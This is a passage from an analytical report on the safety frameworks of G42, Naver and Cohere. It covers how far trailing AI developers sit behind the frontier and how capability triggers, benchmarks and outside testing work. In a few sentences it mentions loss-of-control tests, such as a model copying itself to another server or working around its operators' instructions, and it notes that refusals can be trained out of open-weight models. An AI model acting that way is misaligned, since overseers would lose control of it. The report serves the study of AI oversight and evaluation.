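The external audits were still only planned, with G42 writing that it "will conduct" them every year. A new Executive Council sat above the committees. It had its terms of reference and was "ready to actively engage".

The report gives no result for any named model against either threshold. G42 does not give a biology or cyber score, or identify an outside model it has used for comparison. The report mentions Jais in connection with a training scheme whose participants contributed 14 billion tokens of Arabic text to the model. In October 2025 G42 could reasonably have said that it was still setting up its process. By its own timetable, that explanation stopped applying in February 2026, and a second annual report would have been due around October 2026.

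In September 2025 G42 and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released K2 Think, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model with public weights, built on an Alibaba model. The developers published safety tests of whether it refused harmful requests and resisted attempts to bypass those refusals. These tests show little about what the model could do if someone trained the refusals away, which anyone can attempt because the weights are public. The presumption might well have covered K2 Think, with gpt-oss-120b as the reference, but there is no known published comparison of the two under the framework. It is also unclear whether a model developed jointly with a university counts as "a given G42 model".

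Alongside the framework, G42 launched a tool that could have supplied the evidence, the X-Risks Leaderboard, an open platform for measuring models' risks in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. If it listed G42's models next to outside ones and noted which outside models somebody had cleared, anyone could check the presumption. The October 2025 report's case study of the group's evaluation tools covers M42's leaderboard for clinical models and another for Arabic text, but does not mention the X-Risks Leaderboard. If the X-Risks Leaderboard still has a public page, it is hard to find.

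## Naver and Cohere: no score that brings testing into force

G42's staff can compare a model's benchmark score with another model's. Naver's 2024 framework provided no such score, so someone had to decide when the label "frontier AI" applied. Cohere's framework has no trigger of any kind, so it does not belong with the frameworks that have one, although people usually group it with them.

### Naver's three tiers

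Naver published its first framework on 17 June 2024, four weeks after the Seoul summit. It covered two categories of danger, loss of control and misuse. Loss of control means AI systems "causing severe disempowerment of the human species". Misuse means people using AI to develop biochemical weapons or in other ways that go against its purpose. The framework's tiers apply only to loss of control.

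Naver's *AI Safety Framework (ASF)* (2024) classifies every AI system as hyperscale, frontier or future AI. The evaluation cycle for hyperscale AI is "non-existent". Naver evaluates frontier AI every three months, or sooner if its performance has increased sixfold. It has put off setting a schedule for future AI until those systems' capabilities become clearer.

In the Korean version, Naver appears to leave hyperscale AI out of the table of evaluation cycles, which has the same effect. But one sentence in the English text calls for periodic reviews of large language models, or assessments after major improvements, without exempting any tier. A strict reader could hold Naver to that sentence, but most people would follow the table because it is more specific.

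Naver's frontier schedule was demanding on paper, promising evaluations twice as often as METR's draft for followers requires. But Naver's definitions don't show when a system enters the frontier tier. Naver defines frontier AI as systems with the highest capabilities that exist now or will exist in the next few years. Its definition of hyperscale AI, "hyper-scale AI systems", is circular. Its press release describes frontier systems as those that "perform at the highest level". Naver gives no benchmark, amount of computing power, outside model for comparison or margin, so a model slightly behind the best in the world could go in either tier.

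Naver's sixfold rule is in the frontier column of the table and sets when a system already in the frontier tier must be retested. It is not a threshold for moving a hyperscale system into that tier.

The sixfold threshold is also hard to apply. Scores on most benchmarks cannot rise sixfold, since a model that now scores 20% would have to reach 120%. Naver suggests estimating performance from the computing power used in training, because performance usually rises with size. This is workable but misses improvements in method. If a company doubles its computing power and makes its training three times as efficient, its effective compute rises sixfold, but the raw figure only doubles. METR's draft avoids this by counting effective compute. The error can be very large, as Magic's reported gains in efficiency suggest. Still, the quarterly schedule would have caught a frontier model like that within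 three months, so this flaw matters less than the lack of a rule for entering the tier.

Naver does not explain what its testers would do each quarter. It describes no test for loss of control and no result that would oblige it to stop. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks it surveyed, and Naver's and Cohere's were among the three without any.

### Which tier HyperCLOVA X was in

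Whether Naver had to test its models every quarter depended on how it classed them, and it described them in both ways. In the English framework, Naver calls itself the third in the world to build a "hyperscale sovereign language model" centred on Korean, which suggests the exempt tier. But an August blog post (Naver, 2024) described HyperCLOVA X in a single sentence as both "a frontier AI model" and the world's third "hyper-scale" generative model.

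The post was written for the general public, probably without the tiers in mind, so it would be unfair to treat the sentence as a formal classification. But Naver's own staff used the two labels interchangeably, even though those labels alone determined whether a model was tested every three months or not at all.

If HyperCLOVA X was frontier AI, the framework required about eight quarterly evaluations before Naver replaced it in July 2026. No published results are known. Naver had not promised to publish any, so outsiders can't tell whether it ran the evaluations without releasing the results or classed the model as hyperscale, in which case none were required.

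The safety results that Naver did publish don't measure loss of control. The Asia Business Daily's *Naver HyperCLOVA X Scores Higher in Safety Evaluation Than Other LLMs* covered a technical report in which HyperCLOVA X had the best harmlessness score of the models Naver chose to compare. Naver also regularly tests its models in 14 areas, including hate speech, factual errors and copyright infringement. These tests show how a model behaves when someone provokes it. A test for loss of control would have to check, for instance, whether the model could copy itself to another server or work around its operators' instructions.

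Naver could have used a public measure to sort models into tiers. At the end of December 2025 HyperCLOVA X SEED Think, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, scored 44 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. That score placed it second among Korean models, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Cloud Inference AI Model Listed on Global Benchmark*. If Naver had defined the frontier tier as, say, any model within ten points of the leader on that index, anyone could have checked which models were in it. A model that ranks second in one country hardly has the highest capabilities in existence, so on the most natural reading this one was exempt.

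### Misuse had separate rules

Naver did not defer its work on misuse. The Korean text defines misuse as a risk that exists however technically advanced a system is, so the rules cover hyperscale models too. Magic and G42, by contrast, have triggers that postpone tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons and cyberattacks.

The rules are a matrix that classifies a system by whether it is for general use or a special purpose, such as work with biochemical materials, and by whether its need for safety guardrails is low or high.

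- Naver deploys a general system with a low need for guardrails and monitors it afterwards.
- It withholds a general system with a high need until further safeguards have reduced the risk.
- It opens a special-purpose system with a low need only to authorised users.
- It does not deploy a special-purpose system with a high need.

These are real consequences, and METR counts Naver among the nine companies with conditions for halting deployment. The weakness is in how Naver places a system in the matrix. Staff from different teams identify the risks and estimate their probability, but Naver does not commit them to running a dangerous-capability evaluation first.

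Suppose a general-purpose chatbot has become good at diagnosing failed virology experiments. Its purpose is still general, but whether it needs strong guardrails depends on how good it is at virology, and the reviewers won't know that unless somebody tests it. Naver says it keeps special-use capabilities "off limits" in general systems, but it has to know which capabilities a system has before it can block them.

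In its 2024 framework, Naver promised to test for loss of control at a capability level it never defined. It also promised to make a decision about misuse, but not to run the test that would inform that decision.

### What Naver changed in 2026

Naver released version 2.0 on 7 July 2026 and now calls the earlier document "ASF Beta". It presented the new version at a forum in Seoul the next day, according to *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services* (Lee, 2026).

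| | 2024 framework | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| What Naver reviews | AI systems, by technical tier and intended use | AI services, by domain, breadth of use and likely impact |
| Loss of control | Quarterly evaluations for frontier systems | Not among the risks in the new classification |
| Biochemical weapons | The main example of misuse | Not mentioned |
| Strictest response in the matrix | Do not deploy | An impact assessment before launch and safety evaluations afterwards |

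The new classification builds only on the earlier misuse risks. It combines three groups that Naver wants to protect (users, members of society and the "AI service ecosystem") with three values: life and physical safety, economic value, and freedom from unjust discrimination. A reviewer could raise the risk of a weapon built with a Naver model's help under life and physical safety, but nothing in the document directs anyone to look for that risk.

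Naver gives three reasons for the change. It is building AI into search, shopping and other services, and the same model can carry different risks in each. Many of these services now combine several models, some from other companies, so a review of one model can miss problems that arise from combining them. Finally, South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, so Naver uses the law's category of "high-impact" AI for the riskiest row of its new matrix.

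These are good reasons to review services. A shopping agent that can spend a customer's money needs different checks from a search summary, even if the same model runs both, and a framework based only on model tiers would have required the same checks for each. The new process also applies without a model first reaching a set capability level. Naver says it reviews AI safety from planning through launch and afterward, and Lee says the company has already applied the process to AI Tab, one of its new services.

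But none of the three reasons explains why Naver stopped promising to test its strongest models for loss of control. Naver writes that it is "no longer enough" to consider the safety of a model alone, which implies that somebody still has to consider it. Naver does not argue that severe disempowerment of humanity is a remote concern for a company that runs a search engine, or that the developers of the outside models it uses have already tested them. Both arguments would be reasonable for a developer behind the frontier, but the second would not cover future HyperCLOVA X models, which no outside developer has tested for Naver. And if Naver publishes a model's weights, a service review would cover very little, because other people then build the services.

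In the closing pages, Naver leaves some room to return to the subject. It notes that AI agents increasingly reason and act by themselves within limits that users set, and says it will examine risks that "need to be newly defined", but it sets no date or level of autonomy at which it must do this.

### Who decides at Naver

Naver's board makes the final decision under both versions, through its risk management committee. In 2024 the Future AI Center discussed risks with teams across the company, and a working group decided which risks to take to the board. The centre reported directly to the chief executive and had about 100 members, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Establishes AI Safety Research Organization Directly Under CEO Choi Su-yeon*.

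In March 2026 Naver set up an AI Safety Center under its chief corporate responsibility officer. The Korea Times' *Naver accelerates AI strategy as it eyes record earnings* (2026) reported that Yoo Bong-seok, formerly head of policy and risk management, would take that post in February. The service teams carry out the framework, the AI Safety Center guides and supports them, and the board oversees both. Naver says the center keeps its independence.

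The new arrangement puts one more executive between the safety staff and the chief executive, but it also separates the safety staff from the people who build the models. The head of the old centre, Ha Jung-woo, also ran Naver Cloud's AI innovation centre. On balance the change is probably an improvement. A board that makes the final decision is also a stronger check than G42's committee of executives, provided the difficult questions reach it. Under the 2024 framework, a frontier label would at least have scheduled a check for loss of control every quarter, whereas now a member of staff has to think of raising it.

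Naver has kept the 2024 framework online, which makes the comparison possible. Naver has evidently edited the document since the date on its cover, because the current copy lists the AI Safety Center as its manager, and the centre did not exist until 21 months after that date. The tier table still matches the one Naver posted in August 2024. METR's December 2025 survey credits Naver with a schedule for evaluations and conditions for halting deployment, but it describes the old version, so readers who rely on it will overestimate what Naver currently promises.

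Version 2.0 adds a promise to report regularly on safety work in publications such as a "NAVER AI Safety Progress Report". The first progress report, if it has been published, is hard to find.

### Cohere compares each model with its last one

Cohere's framework would require the same tests even if the company built the most capable model in the world, so its exemption does not depend on capability. By contrast, Magic, G42 and Naver all had clauses under which a stronger model would, at some point, face more testing.

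In its framework, Cohere describes the usual approach of testing models against capability thresholds for catastrophic risks and declines to follow it. It limits its assurance work to risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today". METR found no capability thresholds in the framework, no schedule for evaluations, no commitment to elicitation, and no conditions for halting development or deployment. Stelling and colleagues object that leaving out weapons and loss of control altogether would require great confidence that these risks do not matter.

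Cohere's framework contains a launch test, which the company calls its "bright line". A model is acceptable if performance and safety evaluations show no significant regressions from the versions Cohere has already launched. One of the evaluations is BOLD, a public benchmark for bias in generated text, and Cohere publishes the results. Cohere investigates and fixes any regressions before release. Before each major release, an outside firm also tries to break into the software containers that hold the model.

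This rule makes sense for a business that sells software. A bank that has built a product on one version of a model does not want the next version to leak more data or refuse more ordinary requests. The rule also applies to every significant new version from the start, with no deferral.

A regression is a change for the worse, so a check for regressions can detect a growing dangerous capability only if it includes a test that counts greater skill as a worse result. Cohere's framework includes no such test for weapons or autonomous action. A new model that was better than the last one at chemistry, programming and virology, and no worse at anything else, would therefore pass.

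The rule can also permit a slow decline in the things it does measure. Suppose Cohere treats a fall of more than two points on a safety test as significant, and six successive versions each lose 1.5 points. Every version passes, yet the score drops from 95 to 86. Cohere's stated aim of maintaining or improving performance and security with each version would rule this out, but its actual test is "no significant regressions", and it does not define "significant". Comparing each version with a fixed baseline as well as with the previous version would solve this.

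Anthropic also compares new models with one of its earlier models, but it has fully assessed that earlier model for catastrophic risks. As far as outsiders can tell, Cohere's starting model has had no such assessment. Each new Cohere model could therefore be no worse than the last without anyone knowing how dangerous the first one was.

Cohere's modelling organisation builds the models and also runs the final evaluation. The chief executive delegates the launch decision to the chief scientist, and the framework gives the board no role. Customers can run their own tests, with Cohere's help, before they put a model into a product. But a bank, for example, will test whether the model handles loan documents properly and has no reason to test its knowledge of virology.

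Cohere labelled the framework version 1.0 and promised to update it, but there is no known later version. Cohere still listed the framework on its legal page in August 2026, and the announcement still describes it as the first published version. Cohere's December 2025 post *Building trust in AI* outlines its wider governance practices but does not replace the framework.

### The argument about biology

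Cohere did give a reason for leaving out biological weapons. It argued that research on the subject was immature and often lacked a clear account of how a model would lead to real harm. Studies looked at whether a model helped people find information, but not at the rest of what an attacker would have to do.

The argument comes from *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* by Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), a review with three authors from Cohere or its research lab. They write that an attacker has to form a plan, obtain biological data such as a pathogen's genome, turn the data into a live organism, grow and test it, and then release it. A chatbot that improves the plan may make no difference if the attacker then fails in the laboratory.

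The evidence at the time was thin and mostly reassuring. Researchers at RAND had 45 people plan biological attacks, some with the internet alone and some with a language model as well, and the plans made with a model did not score significantly higher. OpenAI ran a similar study of GPT-4 with 100 people, half with biology doctorates, and found no statistically significant benefit. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 but gave too little detail for anyone to assess the claim.

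Cohere overstated its case when it wrote in its framework that existing research "does not systematically compare" language models with other sources such as the internet. Three of the four studies in the review's table made that comparison. The better objection is that nobody had tested whether the information led to success in the laboratory.

Peppin and colleagues concluded from the weak evidence that the models of 2024 posed no immediate risk. They called for better studies of future models, with proper controls and attention to the whole risk chain, and recommended concentrating on models trained specifically for biology. Their conclusions support testing more carefully, and perhaps testing fewer models, but they do not justify leaving biological risk out of a framework that will apply to future models.

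In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran the kind of study that the review had asked for, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off.

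The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a real laboratory. They worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three central tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus of a type used in gene therapy. Participants received a goal, safety training and an inventory of materials, some of them irrelevant, but no protocol.

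Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed all three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The models did seem to help people make progress, though. In cell culture, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The group with models also succeeded about six days earlier. The researchers broke four of the tasks into a total of 22 steps, and the group with models did better at 21 of them.

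The weak point was assembling DNA. People with access to the models ordered materials sooner but were no more likely to order the right ones, because the models often suggested the wrong sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model.

This is quite good evidence for Cohere's view that a model's knowledge is a poor measure of what a person can do with it. By then the best models were beating experts on written biology tests, but anyone who had predicted from those scores that novices would find the laboratory work easy would have been badly wrong.

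But the trial is weaker evidence of safety than the headline result suggests. Only nine people completed the central tasks, so the estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval running from a fall of about three-quarters in the completion rate to a rise of 2.6 times. In a post hoc analysis that pooled all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a language model makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.6. The model seems likely to provide a small benefit and could provide a moderately large one.

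Newer models have also come out since the trial, and it has become harder to rule out that models give novices serious help. Whether the newer models make novices more successful in a laboratory is still an open question, which another trial could answer.

The trial therefore undermines Cohere's reason for excluding this risk, even though its main result is reassuring. Cohere limited itself to risks that are measurable today, and Hong and colleagues have shown how to measure this one, with an internet control group and real laboratory work. If Cohere's models are clearly worse at biology than those in the trial, they would probably have helped the novices less, and Cohere could use the result in its favour. G42's reference-model trigger is based on the same reasoning. To make this argument, Cohere would need to publish biology scores for its own models.

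### Enterprise customers and open weights

Cohere's other argument is about who uses its models. In its framework, Cohere rates each harm by how likely it is in a business setting. It considers discriminatory summaries of job applications highly likely. It considers malware potentially very damaging but unlikely, because companies typically control what their employees do with internal systems. Cohere adds that the same models in a consumer chatbot would have "a different risk profile".

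The argument is reasonable for a model that runs inside a bank. The bank knows who its employees are, keeps records of what they do and can dismiss them. A terrorist would find it much easier to use almost any other chatbot. But Cohere still has to trust its customers. It says most of them run its models in their own environments, where Cohere cannot see what they type.

In May 2026 Cohere released Command A+, its most capable model at the time, and published the weights. Cohere (2026) presented it as a model for governments and critical infrastructure, but anyone can download it from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. VentureBeat's *Cohere cracks lossless quantization and native citations* reported that this was the company's first release under the Apache 2.0 licence, which does not restrict what people use a model for. Cohere's usage policy applies through its commercial agreements,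 which people who download the weights do not sign.

The model has 218 billion parameters, but a compressed version runs on two H100 chips, which people can rent by the hour. The model card for that version, Cohere Labs' *command-a-plus-05-2026-w4a4*, showed 86,408 downloads in one month. The number of users is certainly smaller, because one person or automated system can download the model many times. Most users are presumably doing ordinary work, but Cohere cannot count on an employer to control how they use the model. Cohere also cannot monitor them or cancel their access, and they can train away the model's refusals.

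So the enterprise argument does not hold once Cohere releases the weights. Its low likelihood rating for malware depends on controls that are missing when a stranger runs the model on a rented server, and Cohere itself says that a different setting needs a different assessment.

Cohere could make a better argument, that publishing Command A+ adds little risk because it is no more dangerous than the strong open-weight models other companies had already published. Those included gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI had tested and cleared. This may well be true, but showing it requires a comparison of what the models can do, which Cohere's framework leaves out. Neither the model card nor Cohere's documentation page for Command A+ gives a dangerous-capability result or compares the model with gpt-oss-120b on biology or cyber tasks.

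## Measuring distance from the frontier and checking the result

A company with a relative trigger has to measure how far its best model is behind the leaders, and G42 has to show that its model scores lower than a model someone has cleared. There is no agreed method for either task. People use single benchmarks, composite indices, training compute and lag in months, and a model can look close to the frontier on one measure and far behind on another.

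### Four measures

A single benchmark is the simplest measure of distance from the frontier, and a clause that takes effect "within five points of the best public score" is easy to understand. But Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, says benchmarks tend to become too easy within one to three years, so a framework that names one will probably outlast the benchmark.

A composite index lasts longer because it combines many benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41. Epoch AI works out how hard each benchmark is from the results of models tested on several of them, and a model gets a higher score for doing well on the harder ones. The units are arbitrary. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and there is no maximum.

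The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, uses a similar method and publishes the formula. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) gave each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is then:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the recorded successes and failures, then scales the results so that each additional 200 points of ability triples the odds of success. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time.

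Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, has a simpler index. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the index as a weighted average of nine tests in four equal categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general). The company runs the models itself under identical conditions, so the scores are easier to compare than those developers report.

Artificial Analysis also keeps changing the tests in its index. In June 2026 it swapped in harder ones to separate the leading models better (Artificial Analysis, 2026), and in August it upgraded its graders, which raised scores slightly (Artificial Analysis, 2026). GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had 51 points in June, according to yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), and 53 by mid-August, according to a comparison posted by the programmer Simon Willison. Sebastian Raschka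 notes in his gallery of models that scores from different versions of the index may reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models. A trigger set at 50 points would therefore need to specify a version of the index, and Artificial Analysis might not run an old version on new models.

Training compute is a useful measure because the developer can calculate it before the model exists, and the choice of prompts doesn't affect it. But it is a poor guide to capability. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train and that xAI's Grok 4, released six months earlier, took 5 × 10²⁶, or 86 times as many. Their ECI scores are almost the same, at 148.2 and 147.4. Epoch calls the Grok figure speculative, but it would have to be far too high for the two models to have used the same amount of compute.

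A figure for the base model also doesn't reflect what the developer does afterwards. The model card *GLM-5.3* reports that Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2. Further training alone raised the score on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, from 24.4% to 54.4%. Model size is no better as a measure. Willison noted that an Alibaba model with 27 billion parameters came within a point of GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion.

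The easiest measure to explain to a non-specialist is lag in months, meaning how long ago the best models were as good as this one is now. The lag depends on what counts as having caught up. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model and looked for the most recent leading model that was not clearly better. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculated the index many times from resampled benchmark scores and counted the open-weight model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. The average lag was four months, or six when Epoch required the open-weight model to have a strictly higher score.

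Another method, described in *How far behind are open models?*, counts the months between the first closed model to reach a given score on a single benchmark and the first open model to do so. This excludes scores that no open model has reached yet, which may turn out to have the longest lags.

The same lag in months can also mean different gaps in capability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability AISI had observed. A developer that stayed exactly four months behind the frontier would have a much larger capability gap for the four months after such a jump.

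### Estimates from 2026

In May, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. In July, CAISI (2026) found GLM-5.2 similar overall to a model six months older, but similar in cyber capability to one only four months older. AISI tested GLM-5.2 on 70 short tasks, each requiring a particular cyber skill, and on simulated networks that the model had to attack from start to finish. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3 on a version of the ECI for cyber benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a September test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly.

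| Source, 2026 | Measure | Model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | ECI | Best open-weight model each day | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| CAISI, May | Benchmarks in five fields | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| yaroslavvb, June | Artificial Analysis index | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| CAISI, July | Overall capability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July | Cyber capability | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
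| AISI, July | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July | Attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September | Furniture assembly | Open-weight models | About 7 months |
| Barry, October | ECI for cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

Estimates of how far GLM-5.2 alone was behind the frontier ranged from 3.4 to almost 7 months, with no change to the model. CAISI's figures are probably the most reliable for overall capability, because it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results and included some that developers could not have trained on. AISI considers its network result weaker evidence than its short-task results because it has fewer networks than tasks.

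These estimates are for the best open-weight models, most of them from large Chinese companies. Cohere's Command A+ and G42's K2 Think are also open-weight, so they must be at least as far from the frontier as the best open-weight model of the day on the same measure. The estimates don't provide a minimum distance for a company like Magic, which keeps its weights private.

### One model, near and far

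OpenAI released GPT-5.5 one day before DeepSeek released V4 Pro, so the two make a fair comparison. Suppose DeepSeek had a framework that required dangerous-capability evaluations once its model came within five points of the best public model. CAISI's scores include the following:

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 97% | 3 |
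| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software | 81% | 74% | 7 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 46% | 33 |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 44% | 34 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity challenges | 71% | 32% | 39 |

DeepSeek would have to start the evaluations immediately if the clause specified the mathematics test, but would be 28 points short of the trigger if it specified ARC-AGI-2. Across all nine of CAISI's benchmarks, the model is within five points of the frontier on four, within ten on six, and at least 33 points behind on the other three.

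The average gap depends on how the benchmarks are weighted. It is about 14 points if all nine benchmarks count equally, but 20 if each of the five fields counts equally, because three of the benchmarks are mathematics tests on which the models are almost level. A company that wrote only "near the frontier on leading benchmarks" could defend almost any answer about whether its model qualifies.

### How a measurement goes wrong

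GPT-5.5 has a perfect score on the mathematics test, so a much better model could not score any higher. Benchmark designers call this saturation, and a sign of it is that old and new models score close together near the top. In Z.ai's model card, for example, all eight models compared on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line, score between 81.0% and 88.8%, with GLM-5.2 at the bottom. On the harder version 3.0, GLM-5.2 scores 4.6% and the best model 34.6%, a gap of 30 points rather than about eight.

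Benchmark saturation makes a trailing developer look closer to the frontier than it is, so a relative trigger takes effect early. That costs money but is not dangerous in itself. However, it gives the company a good reason to change the benchmark, and so a chance to pick a more convenient one. Saturation affects G42's presumption more, because the presumption depends on which of two models scores lower, and near the benchmark's ceiling that is largely luck.

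Test questions in the training data also inflate scores. The sign of this is that a model does much better on public questions than on ones it cannot have seen. LiveCodeBench found this gap by sorting problems by date, and CAISI found a similar pattern with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model was about level with models two months old. On CAISI's own set, which included private tests, it was level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. It was five points behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on the public SWE-Bench Verified and 16 behind on PortBench, which CAISI does not publish.

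This does not prove that DeepSeek trained on the test questions. PortBench is harder, which could explain some of the difference, and a company can train towards the style of a famous test without copying its questions. Epoch reports that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks. For a relative trigger, an inflated score for the follower again leads it to test too early. An inflated score for the other model is dangerous because it can lead the follower to test too little. If G42 compared its model with a cleared one that had memorised the answers, its own model would look weaker than it is, and G42 might skip tests the model needed.

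Weak elicitation usually delays testing, because it makes a follower's model look less capable. One sign of it is a score that keeps rising as testers allow more time, attempts or tokens. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports how long a cyber task can be, in hours of expert work, before a model's success rate drops to half. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex scored 3.1 hours. When the testers reran its failures with a budget of 10 million tokens, the figure rose to 10.5 hours. Some of that increase must be luck, since the testers reran only the failures. But the figure for leading models had been doubling every 5.7 months, and at that rate the increase equals about ten months of progress, which is more than any lag in the table of estimates.

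Testers therefore have to give both models the same budget and tools. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an industry guide, also recommends using consistent prompts, checking for leaked test questions, and separating what a model refuses to do from what it cannot do. Even AISI, a government body, acknowledges that it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly because it did not tailor its methods to them.

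The last failure is the hardest to notice, because it can happen even when every measurement is accurate. A model can trail overall and still match or lead the best models in one hazardous field, and nobody will see this without testing that field separately. According to CAISI, GLM-5.2 was two months closer to the frontier in cyber than overall. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that its successor, GLM-5.3, scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding security flaws and confirming that they are real, against 83.8% for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. GLM-5.3 was far behind at turning flaws into working attacks, scoring 54.4% to Mythos 5's 78.0%.

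Z.ai writes in the model card that its cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". The company would not have seen this from a general index. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, an AI vendor's analysis of 18 Artificial Analysis metrics, found that the average lag of open models had stayed at just under five months. Over the same period, the lag in coding had shrunk from 15 months to one or two, while most of the other lags had grown. Epoch warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI score even if it is very capable in its field. Epoch's separate indices cover mathematics, software engineering and cyber, so a developer worried about biology would have to make its own comparison.

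### The frontier that outsiders cannot see

All these measurements compare a follower with models that outsiders can test. Epoch notes that leading laboratories do not always release their most capable models, for reasons of safety, business or competition. The real frontier is therefore further ahead than the public one, by an amount only the laboratories know. According to hugobowne, in *Epoch AI*, Anthropic keeps its own version of the ECI, built mostly on internal benchmarks, and its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's.

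Whether unreleased models affect a trigger depends on its wording. If a clause refers to "the best public model", they make no difference. If it refers to "the most advanced models", as the Seoul commitments do, a developer that has caught up with the best public models could argue that it is still behind an unreleased one. It would very likely be right, but outsiders could not tell by how much, and being behind would not make its own model any less dangerous.

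### Who can check

The developer knows its own model best. It knows the training compute, can test unfinished versions and can train away refusals. But it has mixed motives, because its sales staff want the model to look close to the frontier, while a trigger gives the company a reason to want it to look far behind. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, it published 35 benchmark results, and by scaling01's count in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), the model beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them. A company that advertises such results can hardly claim to be too far behind to need testing, so outsiders should read a follower's launch announcements alongside its safety framework.

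The Frontier Model Forum suggests separating the people who assess a model from those who develop it. That would help with honest mistakes, but it would not let outsiders confirm the score.

Public leaderboards differ in how much they verify. Artificial Analysis runs the tests itself. Epoch AI combines its own tests with scores from leaderboards and developers. It requires at least four benchmark results before it gives a model an ECI score, so a small company's model that few people have tested may not get one.

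Government institutes have private tests and specialists to run them. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud computers with the settings DeepSeek recommends, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly. Attacking one of AISI's simulated networks requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Once such a test exists, it is cheap to run. An attempt with GLM-5.2 cost about $46.

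A lack of attention limits the institutes' testing more than a lack of money does. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro because they were candidates for the most cyber-capable open-weight model. A typical model from Cohere, Naver or G42 would not be a candidate, so the institutes' published results mostly cover developers that have almost caught up with the frontier.

How the developer releases the model determines what these outsiders can do without the developer's help. Many companies offer a model only through an API, which lets customers send requests to the model while its weights stay on the company's servers.

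| Task for an outsider | Open-weight model | API-only model | Unreleased model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run a benchmark | Yes, on any suitable computer | Yes, through the developer's filters | No |
| Train away refusals | Yes | Not without the developer's help | No |
| Estimate training compute | Often, from published details | Usually a guess | No |
| Repeat the test a year later | Yes | Only if the developer still offers that version | No |

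An API-only model can score too low because the service blocks some questions. Artificial Analysis says this can happen but considers the effect on its own scores immaterial. The effect could be much larger in biology or cyber, where filters are strictest. Compute estimates are also less certain for closed models. Epoch rates its figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro as likely and its figure for GPT-5 as speculative, and gives none for many others.

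Outsiders can check almost everything about a model with open weights, but usually too late for the developer to withdraw it. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and CAISI completed its assessment on 8 July, by which time anyone could have kept a copy. It is better for outsiders to test a model after it launches on an API but before its weights are released, while the developer can still change its release plans. Moonshot left up to 11 days between Kimi K3's API launch and the release of its weights. In a preliminary joint test, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) found the model significantly below the most recent frontier models in cyber. Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

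Outsiders can test an unreleased model only if its developer invites them. Epoch and METR tested Claude Mythos Preview before its release, but a developer behind the frontier that wants to stay below its trigger has little reason to invite outside testers.

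## Whether a follower can defer testing indefinitely

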